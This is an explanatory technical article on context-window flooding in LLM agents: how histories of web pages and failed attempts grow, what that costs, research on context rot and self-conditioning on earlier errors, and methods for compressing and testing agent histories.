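# Context-window flooding in LLM agents: failed attempts, accumulated web history and selective compression

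## What an agent's context window holds and how it fills

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. An agent is an LLM working in a loop, in which it calls a tool such as a web browser or search engine, reads the result and decides which tool to call next. The model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Each new call to the model includes the record of the agent's earlier steps, so old web pages and failed attempts keep taking up space. On long tasks, this can cause context-window flooding, where failed attempts and stale results make up so much of the record that needed information drops out or goes unused.

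People who only chat with a model rarely have this problem, because a conversation involves far fewer calls than an agent makes. *Context Compression for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten an agent's input, reports that the longest runs of working agents last hundreds of turns. It also cites an estimate by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team of agents about fifteen times as many.

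### The agent loop

A run begins with an instruction from the user, such as to find a flight. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, which is a request to use one of its tools with particular inputs. The program around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and collects the observation. The observation is whatever the tool returns, such as a web page, a list of search results or an error message. The harness then calls the model again with the observation included. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches its step limit.

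The model keeps nothing between these calls. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes an LLM without added memory as a "stateless text generator", so each call must include any information the model needs from the previous step. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) shows how this makes requests grow in Pi, a coding agent. The first request contains a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the definitions of the available tools and the user's message. When the model replies with a tool call, the harness runs it and sends a new request that repeats all of this and adds the tool call and its result at the end. The next request repeats that one in full and adds to it again. This growing record of instructions, reasoning, actions and observations is the agent's history. Once the history no longer fits in the window, the request fails with an error.

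The habit of appending everything goes back to *ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues. They defined the context at step t as the full sequence of observations (o) and actions (a) up to that point:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

ReAct added the "thought", a piece of reasoning that changes nothing in the outside world and goes into the context for later steps to use. Keeping everything in the context was reasonable in its experiments because the runs were short. In the question-answering tests, a search returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, a lookup returned one sentence, and the agent had five or seven steps to answer, so a complete run brought in a few dozen sentences at most.

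Builders of web agents adopted this convention but soon had to modify it. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), a benchmark that tests agents on older and newer versions of the same websites, states the formal rule much as *ReAct* did: the model's next response depends on all observations and all of its own responses so far. It adds that several full pages can overflow the window or confuse the agent, so the usual approximation is to keep only the latest page and the model's earlier responses. The text-based harness in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) instead limits the input to 26,000 tokens. When the input would exceed that limit, the harness replaces the oldest turns with a short summary of facts, so that the system prompt and the newest page always stay in the window.

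### What occupies the window

Every call in a task includes the same system prompt, user instruction, any project files that the harness loads at the outset, and tool definitions, which give the name, purpose and inputs of each tool the agent may use. A tool definition takes up room in every call, sometimes a lot, even if the agent never uses the tool. The survey reports that Anthropic cut one workflow's token use from 150,000 to 2,000 by letting the agent call its tools through code, which kept most of the definitions and the data passing between tools out of the window.

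The rest grows with each turn as the model adds reasoning, tool calls and the observations they return. Observations usually take up the most space. The survey cites a measurement by researchers at the software company JetBrains, who found that observations make up about 84% of an average turn of SWE-agent, an agent that repairs software. The figure comes from one agent in one study, and the survey warns against treating it as a constant, but it suggests that observations are the first thing to check when a window fills up.

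In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks*, a web observation contains the instruction, the agent's last action, any error message, the page's address and a list of the visible elements the agent can click, each with a short identifier such as "a51". The error message is about a line long and the page content is far longer, so a failed click or a rejected form uses about as many tokens as a successful one.

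How much of the context window a web page fills depends on the form in which the harness presents it. *WebArena* (2023), an early benchmark of realistic websites for agents, offered pages as raw HTML, screenshots or accessibility trees. HTML is the markup from which a browser builds a page and its internal model of that page, the document object model (DOM). The accessibility tree is the structure that browsers maintain for screen readers, and it lists each element with its role and label. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of a single form field, "Total Weight (kg)", which took more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of accessibility tree. The tree is less useful when a site labels its elements poorly, and many commercial sites fall short of the accessibility guidelines. A harness can also extract the readable text of a page and discard most of the structure.

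Page sizes vary widely, and so do estimates of them. *Prune4Web* (2025) puts the DOM of a modern page at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. *Beyond Pixels* (Schiepanski and Piël, 2025) gives the fullest comparison. It captured 52 page states from live websites in several forms and estimated the length of the text forms at about four bytes per token. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) instead counted the average input per step while an agent worked through WorkArena L1, a set of 330 office tasks such as ordering items and filling in forms. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) measured accessibility trees on WebArena and grouped those below 10,000 tokens by size.

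| Form of the page | Size in tokens | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML | Mean 139,780; 5th to 95th percentile 13,390 to 498,390 | Schiepanski and Piël, live sites |
| Raw HTML | 56,653 per step, including the rest of the prompt | Enomoto and colleagues, WorkArena L1 |
| Accessibility tree | 6,720 per step, including the rest of the prompt | Enomoto and colleagues, WorkArena L1 |
| Accessibility tree | Group averages from 2,170 to 9,800 (larger trees left out) | Kerboua and colleagues, WebArena |
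| Extracted text, with buttons and links kept | Mean 5,240; 5th to 95th percentile 1,130 to 11,420 | Schiepanski and Piël, live sites |
| Screenshot | Mean 2,290; 5th to 95th percentile 170 to 7,630 | Schiepanski and Piël, live sites |
| Screenshot with numbered marks and a text list of them | Mean 3,780; 5th to 95th percentile 650 to 11,380 | Schiepanski and Piël, live sites |

On WorkArena, the accessibility tree is roughly an eighth the size of the HTML, close to the tenfold reduction that Kerboua and colleagues give as a rule of thumb. They add that trees still often run to tens of thousands of tokens. In Schiepanski and Piël's sample, 42% of the raw HTML pages would not have fitted in the 128,000-token window of GPT-4o, the model they tested, even with no history.

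Windows have since grown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, up to 922,000 of them for input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists one million tokens for that model, released in September 2026. Some models still have smaller windows. On Anthropic's paid plans, several older models offer 500,000 tokens in chat and others 200,000, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* A million tokens can hold about 150 WorkArena steps as accessibility trees, or seven average live web pages as raw HTML.

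Keeping old pages in context can improve an agent's performance. Enomoto and colleagues also varied how many past accessibility trees the agent could see. For GPT-5.1, adding the trees from the last four steps raised the average input from 6,720 to 26,184 tokens, and adding nine raised it to 39,011. The success rate rose from 55.8% to 58.8% in both cases, and most of the other models they tested also improved. Agents with some history tended to repeat their previous action less often. Sending only what had changed since the previous step cut the nine-step input to 13,670 tokens, and GPT-5.1's success rate was still 58.8%. These tasks allowed at most fifteen steps, so the results may not hold for tasks of over a hundred.

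### Why the reading grows faster than the history

If the fixed part of the prompt takes 3,000 tokens and each turn adds 5,000 tokens of reasoning, tool call and observation, a moderate figure given the page sizes above, then the prompt is 3,000 tokens long on the first call, 8,000 on the second and 13,000 on the third. On the thirtieth call it includes 29 earlier turns and is 3,000 + 29 × 5,000 = 148,000 tokens long. The growing prompt would have overflowed GPT-4o's window a few calls earlier, but 148,000 tokens fill only about a seventh of a million-token window.

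Over the thirty calls, the model processes a total of 3,000 + 8,000 + … + 148,000 = 2,265,000 tokens, of which only 148,000 are distinct. On average, it processes each distinct token about fifteen times.

For a run of n calls, with a fixed prompt of F tokens and g new tokens per turn, the total is

nF + g × n(n − 1)/2

The second term soon becomes much larger than the first, and it grows with the square of n. The model processes each turn's text again in every later call, and a longer run has both more turns and more later calls per turn. Doubling the example to sixty calls doubles the final prompt to 298,000 tokens, but quadruples the total input across all calls to about 9 million tokens.

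A prompt cache, which is a provider's store of input that the model has already processed, can lower the cost of this rereading. When a new request begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, the provider reuses the stored work and charges less for that part. Caching works best for an agent that only appends to its history, since each request begins with the whole of the previous one.

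OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens for ordinary input to GPT-6 Astra, $12.50 for writing input to the cache and $1 for reading it back. The input for the thirty-call run would cost $22.65 without a cache. With a cache it costs about $4, of which $1.85 is for writing the 148,000 tokens once and $2.12 is for rereading them, so rereading is already the larger part even at a tenth of the normal price. Sixty calls would cost about $12.50, roughly three times as much as thirty. The true figure would be higher because OpenAI doubles its input and cache prices for prompts above 272,000 tokens, a length the longer run reaches at its 55th call.

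Cheaper cache reads delay the point at which rereading costs more than new text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists ordinary input at $8 per million tokens and cache reads at $0.20. At those prices, ignoring any charge for writing to the cache, the total cost of rereading exceeds that of new text only after about eighty calls. *Context Compression for Long-Horizon AI Agents* notes that caching "softens the constant but not the trend", so rereading still becomes the larger cost eventually.

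Cached tokens still take up as much of the context window as any others, and the model still has to find the relevant information among them. Because the match must be exact from the first token onward, deleting or rewriting something early in the history also loses the discount on everything after it.

### A small task: finding a flight

A single decision may need only a small part of the history, as an invented example illustrates. A user asks for the cheapest direct flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 14 March, including one checked bag. The harness presents pages as accessibility trees and has a tool that fills in and submits a form in one call. The agent searches the web, opens a flight-search site and submits the form. The site rejects the first submission because of the date format and the second because the airport must be chosen from the site's own list. The third works. The agent then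 looks at the cheapest flight, A, which costs €118 without a bag, checks the airline's baggage rules, which put a bag at €45, and opens flight B, which costs €155 with a bag included. It has now opened six pages and made eight calls, and in the ninth it must choose between the two flights.

| What the history holds | Tokens | What the ninth call needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, tool definitions, user's request | 3,000 | All of it |
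| Page 1: web search results | 3,000 | Nothing |
| Page 2: flight-search form | 5,000 | Nothing |
| The form again, with the date error | 5,000 | Nothing, unless the agent has to search again |
| The form again, with the airport error | 5,000 | Nothing, unless the agent has to search again |
| Page 3: list of flights | 9,000 | The rows for direct flights, about 200 tokens |
| Page 4: flight A | 4,000 | Price and "no bag", about 50 tokens |
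| Page 5: baggage rules | 6,000 | One fee, about 30 tokens |
| Page 6: flight B, now on screen | 4,000 | All of it, since the agent will act on this page |
| Reasoning and tool calls from eight turns | 1,600 | Nothing that the pages do not already supply |
| Total | 45,600 | About 7,300 |

On the ninth call, 16% of the tokens the model reads are necessary. Among the old observations, which exclude the fixed prompt and the current page, the figure is 280 of 37,000 tokens, or less than 1%. The two failed submissions and their reasoning added 10,400 tokens to the history. Because the model reread them on every later call, they account for 57,200 of the 212,200 tokens it read over the nine calls. If the harness had sent raw HTML of average size, the eight observations would have totaled 1.12 million tokens, too many even for GPT-6 Astra's context window.

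The needed tokens are also scattered. The baggage fee determines which flight is cheaper, since flight A with a bag costs €163 and flight B €155, but it appears in one line of an otherwise useless page. A rule that deleted every page but the current one would save most of the tokens but lead the agent to the wrong flight. The form errors aren't useful now, but if the user next asks for a return flight, their two rules about dates and airport names will prevent two more failed submissions.

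### What flooding costs, and three ways to reduce it

Flooding makes an agent more expensive to run, slower and worse at making decisions. The expense rises because the model rereads the accumulated context with every message. The survey mentions an unaudited report from a user of OpenClaw, an agent that runs continuously. The user said that accumulated context filled more than half of a 400,000-token window, so every message resent about 230,000 tokens.

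The delay arises because the model must process its input before it can begin to answer. According to the survey, the developers of OpenHands, another coding agent, found that the average response took 16 seconds by the hundredth step when the history was not shortened. Schiepanski and Piël measured single calls and found that GPT-4o took 1.5 times as long with 5,240 tokens of extracted text as with a 1,460-token list of a page's controls, and 2.3 times as long with 30,730 tokens of reduced HTML. A prompt cache also reduces the delay, since the provider does not have to process the stored part again.

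Worse decisions are the hardest effect of a long context to notice, because they don't show up in the bill or the response time. A model's performance tends to decline as its input grows, even when the input still fits in the window. This is called context rot. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* attributes it partly to how these models work. Each token can attend to every other, so n tokens form n² pairs, which the model has more trouble tracking as n grows. Training data also contains more short texts than long ones. Anthropic describes the decline as gradual, so an agent may get worse for a long time before any error message appears.

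Compression is the general term for shortening a history, and it takes three main forms. Trimming deletes or shortens parts of the history and leaves the rest unchanged. Summarisation, which many engineers call compaction, replaces older history with a shorter text that a model writes. Isolation does part of the work in a separate context and returns only the result to the main one.

In the flight example, trimming would remove the three copies of the search form. Summarisation would reduce the first five pages to a few sentences with the prices, the fee and the form's two rules. Isolation would send a second agent to read the baggage page and report back "€45". Anthropic's sub-agents do this on a larger scale. Each may use tens of thousands of tokens and often returns 1,000 to 2,000. All three methods require a judgement about what will matter later. When the agent opened the baggage page,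 it had not yet seen the price of flight B, so it had no indication that the fee would decide the choice.

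## Finding out whether the accumulated history is causing failures

A long run may fail because its history outgrew the context window, because the history fit but led the model to worse decisions, or because the task was hard, in which case the difficulty caused both the failure and the long history. All three appear as a long run that failed, but they need different remedies. A larger window helps only if the agent ran out of space. Compression can help in that case too, and also when old pages and failed attempts are making the model's decisions worse. Neither helps much if the task is beyond the model's ability.

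### How long searches end

Running out of context window is the easiest cause to check because it usually leaves a trace, such as an error or a run that stops without an answer. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, checked for this in web search agents built on four open models. Qwen3.5 had a window of 256,000 tokens, and GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0 and MiniMax-M2.5 had about 200,000. The agents could search, open a page to extract the passages relevant to their goal, and submit an answer. They kept their full history for up to 100 turns.

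The questions came from three benchmarks. BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch ask for facts that take many searches of the live web to find, while BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of documents. A separate model read each final answer, along with the last piece of reasoning before it, and sorted the endings into four types:

- In a confident answer, the agent believes that it has met every condition in the question.
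- In an uncertain answer, the agent names an answer but admits in its reasoning that it could not confirm something. One agent gave an aircraft's serial number without having verified a clue about factory modifications.
- An agent gives up when it states that it cannot solve the problem.
- A run has no answer when it reaches the window or turn limit first.

The judge agreed with human annotators on 98.7% of 300 runs. On BrowseComp, the runs ended as follows.

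| Model | Correct | Confident but wrong | Uncertain and wrong | Gave up | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 35.0% | 11.6% | 33.6% | 19.8% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 33.8% | 8.0% | 19.6% | 38.6% | 0% |
| GLM-5.0 | 44.6% | 10.6% | 26.2% | 18.6% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 36.0% | 10.6% | 48.2% | 5.2% | 0% |

No BrowseComp run exhausted the context window, so a larger one would not have helped any of them. In 45% to 58% of runs, the agent gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer with plenty of room left in its window. Xia and colleagues call both outcomes inconclusive search failures. According to an earlier draft of the paper, Qwen3.5's history averaged 57,800 tokens, less than a quarter of its window.

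The mix of failures was different on the other benchmarks. On BrowseComp-Plus, 1.6% to 8.0% of runs had no answer, so the limits mattered a little. On xbench-DeepSearch, confident wrong answers were more common than inconclusive failures for all four models.

Accuracy dropped sharply as runs got longer, and inconclusive failures came to dominate. Context rot would produce this pattern, but so would a mix of easy questions that take a few searches and hard ones that take many.

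### Separating length from difficulty

Xia and colleagues tried to rule out question difficulty as the cause by running each question five times and grouping questions by how often the model got them right. In the easiest group, where the model succeeded at least four times out of five, inconclusive endings were still common among the few failures, particularly on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus. Difficulty alone therefore does not explain why the model stopped on these questions. But an unlucky early search can lead to both a long run and a bad ending, so the accumulated history is not the only remaining explanation.

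To measure what the history contained, a judge model also read the reasoning at every step and labelled the step a struggle if the agent was repeating failed attempts or making no progress. Ordinary planning and routine tool use did not count. The struggle score is the percentage of a run's steps labelled as struggles. Among GLM-4.7's runs of similar length on BrowseComp-Plus, those with higher scores generally ended inconclusively more often. Longer runs also generally ended inconclusively more often than shorter runs with similar scores. The four models showed broadly the same trends on BrowseComp.

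The struggle score overlaps with the outcome it is meant to explain. Under the judge's instructions, an agent is struggling if it says it still cannot find or verify the answer, and agents often say this when they are about to give up. Hard questions also produce more failed searches, so a high score may reflect the question's difficulty as much as the accumulated history.

When an agent gave up or submitted an uncertain wrong answer, Xia and colleagues told it to continue searching, up to twice per run. This barely changed the rate of inconclusive failures on BrowseComp, which fell from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5. The researchers conclude that prompting has little effect unless the accumulated context changes too. The result suggests that the agents were not just stopping out of habit, but it could also mean that the questions were too hard for the models.

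Coding benchmarks allow a larger comparison, since many agents have attempted the same tasks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on 500 software repairs. For all 19 agents, failed runs were longer than the same agent's successful runs, by 14% to 112%. But when different agents were compared on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. This was true on 263 of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not.

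Results can differ because of task difficulty when one agent is followed across many tasks, or because of agent ability when several agents are compared on one task. Repeated runs of the same agent on the same task would avoid both problems, but this dataset has only one run for each agent-task pair.

Failures can also lengthen the context. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that failed runs usually had larger contexts, partly because failed commands and edits add error messages and diagnostic output to the history. There were exceptions, including on a benchmark of demanding software tasks, where one model's successful runs averaged 82,200 tokens of context and its failed runs averaged 72,300.

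The most recent evidence covers models from the second half of 2026. *ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) tested nine coding agents, including some using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The researchers removed features from a web application and asked the agent to restore them by studying a working copy. Each task removed either a single feature or a chain of features that depended on one another. As the chain grew from one feature to eight, the median prompt rose from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens per step, and the average success rate fell from 83.4% to 23.1%. To see whether the longer prompts caused the drop, they compared runs with similar prompt sizes.

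| Average prompt per step | One feature | Four features | Eight features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 80,000 tokens | 82.6% | 51.8% | 24.2% |
| 80,000 to 120,000 tokens | 77.0% | 39.5% | 22.5% |
| 120,000 to 200,000 tokens | 54.5% | 33.3% | 23.1% |

Success falls steeply along every row, where prompt size is roughly constant, so longer prompts cannot account for most of the decline. In the columns for tasks with one and four features, success is lower when prompts are longer, but with eight features it is almost unchanged. Each column still mixes easier and harder tasks. Within individual tasks, the correlation between prompt size and success was slightly positive, at +0.11. That figure pools nine models, so it could hide some harm from longer prompts if the stronger models also tended to build up longer prompts.

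### What happens when the harness deletes old history

A better test keeps the task the same and changes the history. Xia and colleagues ran such an experiment in their draft of 2 June 2026, but the later version leaves it out. At each step, the harness kept the latest three turns intact and removed some or all of the content of earlier turns. One condition removed tool responses but kept the agent's reasoning and its record of what it had searched for. Another removed the reasoning and kept the tool responses. The most drastic condition removed everything older than three turns.

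The first two conditions had opposite effects on the length of the history on BrowseComp.

| What the harness removed | Qwen3.5: average history | Qwen3.5: turns | GLM-4.7: average history | GLM-4.7: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57,800 tokens | 22.3 | 67,100 tokens | 27.5 |
| Old tool responses | 20,700 tokens | 40.5 | 18,400 tokens | 48.5 |
| Old reasoning | 71,700 tokens | 27.6 | 73,200 tokens | 32.4 |

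Removing the tool responses cut the history by about two thirds or more, but the agents took nearly twice as many turns. The draft attributes the extra turns to lost progress, since the agents had to look things up again. Removing only the tool responses or only the reasoning lowered the overall rate of inconclusive failures. Removing the reasoning did so even though the histories grew longer, so the number of tokens cannot fully explain these failures. Removing everything brought inconclusive failures close to zero, but many more runs ended without any answer.

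The draft's conclusion that the accumulated context directly causes agents to give up is true in a narrow sense, but it does not show that the context made them reason badly. Giving up can be a sensible response to many failed searches. If the history is deleted so that an agent sees only its last three turns, it has no record of the thirty queries that found nothing. It always appears to be near the start of its search, so it has little reason to stop, however well or badly it is reasoning.

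This objection is weaker for the condition that removed only tool responses, because the agent could still see its earlier reasoning and queries and so had some record of how long it had been searching. The revised paper compares seven methods, including one that appears to follow the same rule, and reports that method's accuracy. With this method, Qwen3.5's rate of inconclusive failures on BrowseComp fell by 19.6 percentage points, from 53.4% to 33.8%. Correct answers rose by 8.8 points, from 35.0% to 43.8%. Confident wrong answers rose by 6.6 points, from 11.6% to 18.2%, and runs without an answer rose by 4.2 points. For GLM-4.7, inconclusive failures fell by 19.2 points and correct answers rose by 8.2. In both models, accuracy rose by less than half as much as inconclusive failures fell.

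Even the higher accuracy does not prove that the agent made better decisions at each step. Qwen3.5's tool calls per question rose from 21.7 to 40.5, and every extra search is another chance to find the answer. Xia and colleagues describe shortening the history as a way of using more computation on a question. When they allowed several attempts per question and compared methods at the same number of tool calls, the full-history agent could match or beat the best alternative on xbench-DeepSearch, but not on the other two benchmarks.

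Extra turns can also be wasted. *T1* (2026), which describes training agents that work in a computer terminal, reports that a settings mismatch made 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary fail. The harness fell back on a short fragment of the history. The agents repeated work they had already finished, and the average run lengthened from 22 turns to 30.

### Whether length alone does harm

The clearest evidence that length itself does harm comes from tests on single questions, where researchers can control everything else. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and coding, and put irrelevant text between the facts and the question. To check that the model could find the facts, they separately asked it to recite them word for word. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B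 recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than with short prompts.

To make the filler less distracting, they then replaced the essays with blank spaces, and finally masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it at all. Masking left only the added distance between the facts and the question. Performance still fell. On a task that required adding three numbers from a list of fifty, 30,000 masked tokens lowered Llama's accuracy by 50 points from 97%, and that of Mistral-7B, another small open model, by 34 points from 66%. In a further test with blank filler, they put the facts directly before the question, and performance on some tasks still fell by as much as 20%.

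The larger commercial models mostly lost less performance. With blank filler, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0's score on school mathematics rose. The results for Claude are harder to interpret because the paper prints the same row of figures for two tasks. All these models are now old, and none of the tests involved an agent.

Shortening the prompt recovered much of the loss. Du and colleagues had Mistral copy out the relevant facts, then answer from a new prompt containing only those facts and the question. This raised its accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7% on school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays added as filler. The method works only if the model can find the right facts to copy.

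In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on web agents. They split each of 56 web tasks into two parts, with the second relying on something from the first. For example, an agent might look for hotels near an airport and later have to find restaurants near "that airport". Between the two parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the history reached a set length between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens. With nothing inserted, o4-mini succeeded on 46.2% of tasks and GPT-4.1 on 44.4%. At 150,000 tokens, these rates fell to 21.2% and 2.7%. The agents often repeated an ineffective action until they ran out of steps. These models, too, are from 2025 or earlier.

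The inserted records changed the task as well as adding length, so the drop is not due to length alone. They left the agent on the website of the last unrelated task, so it first had to remember which site to return to, and it often continued the unrelated task instead. Across the tests, GPT-4.1 failed to return to the right site in 72% of runs. In 37% of runs, o4-mini reached the right site but still failed, so forgetting the site was only part of the problem.

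Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues that the number of steps matters more than the length of the context. The study tested nine models, most of them small or several generations old, on chains of dependent operations, such as a series of changes to account balances. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% when the models had the full history, and by about half when they had a shortened history that carried only some information forward. Mittal takes this as evidence against context rot, but the shortened history also lacked some of the models' own earlier work, which they may have needed. The experiment shows that careless shortening can do more harm than a long context, but it doesn't settle whether a long context does any harm.

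There is little direct evidence about the newest models. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that difficulty matters much more than length in coding tasks with prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. However, the study observed histories of different lengths and did not vary the history on the same task. Xia and colleagues left out closed models because their providers usually encrypt the reasoning needed to classify endings. Anyone building an agent on a current model will therefore learn more from testing that agent than from published averages.

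### A procedure for testing an agent

To test for this, the harness should first log how many tokens in each call come from the fixed prompt, each tool's observations, error messages, and the model's reasoning and tool calls. In the flight example, the log would show that three copies of the same search form made up about a third of the ninth call. The log should also record how each run ended and whether the harness dropped any text, because a harness that silently removes old turns to stay under a limit can lose needed information without producing an error.

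The next step is to compare outcomes at different history lengths among tasks of equal difficulty. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that the length of a run reflects both the difficulty of the task and the behaviour of the agent. The most reliable way to hold difficulty equal is to run each task several times with the same model and settings, then compare the successes and failures within each task. Tasks that always succeed or always fail can't be used for this comparison. Measuring the history at a fixed point, such as the tenth turn, is better than measuring it at the end, because a failing run keeps accumulating errors and its final length is partly a result of the failure. If runs of the same task fail more often when their histories are longer, the history is a plausible cause.

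An experiment can then show whether the history is causing the failures. The tester saves the history and the state of the website or files partway through a run, then restarts from that point many times. Some restarts get the full history and others a shortened one, with the same number of turns and tool calls left. The shortened history must keep every fact that the rest of the task requires. In the flight example, it would have to keep the baggage fee but could leave out the web search results and the three copies of the form, which would cut the ninth call from 45,600 tokens to 27,600.

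If the agent does worse with the shortened history, the deletion may have removed something useful, even if the agent could look it up again. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that, in a test environment where agents could repeat any lookup, success fell as the space for history shrank.

If the agent does better with the shortened history, two more tests help explain why. The first replaces the deleted pages with neutral filler of the same length. If the agent still does better than with the full history, the content of the old pages was causing failures. If the improvement disappears, the problem was their length. The second test keeps the history short but adds a line stating how many turns and searches the agent has already used. If the agent starts giving up again, the short history had helped partly by hiding how long the search had gone on.

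The comparison should count correct answers, because an agent that gives up less often may only be making more confident mistakes or leaving more runs unfinished. Detecting a small difference requires many restarts. With 100 restarts per version and a success rate near 40%, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points.

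## What a failed attempt in the history does to later steps

A failed attempt takes up space in the history like any other text, and Du and colleagues found that even blank filler can lower a model's accuracy. The content of the failure may also do harm. Language models learn to continue text in keeping with what came before, so a history full of mistakes could lead to more of them. But a failure can also show the agent what not to try again. To tell whether the content does harm, researchers have to compare a history that contains failures with an equally long one that does not.

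### Wrong answers in a running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, made this comparison with a simple task. They gave a model a list of 100 common words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, added its number to a running total and reported the result. If the total was 20 and the next word stood for −64, the right answer was −44. The prompt supplied both the facts and the plan, so the model only had to execute it.

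Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. They were close to perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. But by turn 15, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. These models answered without writing out any reasoning first.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The growing length of the history or the mistakes in it could explain this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, any decline since the first turn comes from length. A wrong total takes up about as much space as a right one, so any further decline as the share of errors rises comes from the errors.

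Sinha and colleagues found both effects. They call the second one self-conditioning, meaning that a model is more likely to make a mistake when its history contains its own earlier mistakes. Larger models coped better with length. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose, so size did not eliminate self-conditioning.

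This result is causal, since only the history differed, but the task is narrow. Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in annotated logs of failed agent runs. They judged that self-conditioning resembled roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. These judgements are subjective, and a log cannot show that an early mistake caused a later one.

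A single wrong value can also persist without causing any new mistakes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, process a ledger of 400 records and number each one. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's earlier output, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. When Serval inserted a line with the correct count before every later record, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. In a separate test, a block of irrelevant text before each record made the count go wrong in every run.

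Larger commercial models have a similar weakness in ordinary chats. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong solutions into a chat as if the model had given them, then asked the question again. This lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 36% on coding problems and 37% on spatial reasoning.

The models often copied the inserted mistake. After ten repetitions of the mistake, seven small open models gave the same wrong answer in 75% to 99% of the cases where they were wrong. Choosing at random among the three wrong options on a four-option question would produce that answer in a third of those cases.

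Neither the chats nor the running sum gave any sign that the earlier answers were wrong. An agent's failed action usually returns an error message, which gives the model a reason not to repeat the action.

### Whether reasoning before answering removes the effect

When Sinha and colleagues turned on the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, may have weakened its tendency to continue a pattern. They also suggest that the model may have worked out each turn independently because the harness removed the reasoning from earlier turns. Its reasoning did not refer back to its earlier answers. This is possible with a running sum because the model can recompute the total from the earlier words,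 which are all still in the prompt. An agent that needs to know what a website did after its last click cannot ignore its history in the same way.

Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step still became less accurate as the share of errors in their earlier working rose. Telling models to check their previous total at every turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks used up the context window sooner. The same instruction made almost no difference to the Qwen3 reasoning models.

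*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models can still do worse on harder problems after earlier failures. The researchers gave 11 such models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, either alone or with one or two wrong draft solutions. When they included drafts, they told the model to check each one step by step and then write a correct solution. They chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. The results below are for 21 problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, with 16 answers per problem.

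| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 41.4% |

Even with its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B lost 13 points with one wrong draft, so the protection the Qwen3 family showed in the running sum does not extend to these problems. The two commercial models lost much less. GPT-5 dropped about six points here and on one other contest, but hardly changed on the other two. Gemini 3 Pro lost less than four points on each of the four contests.

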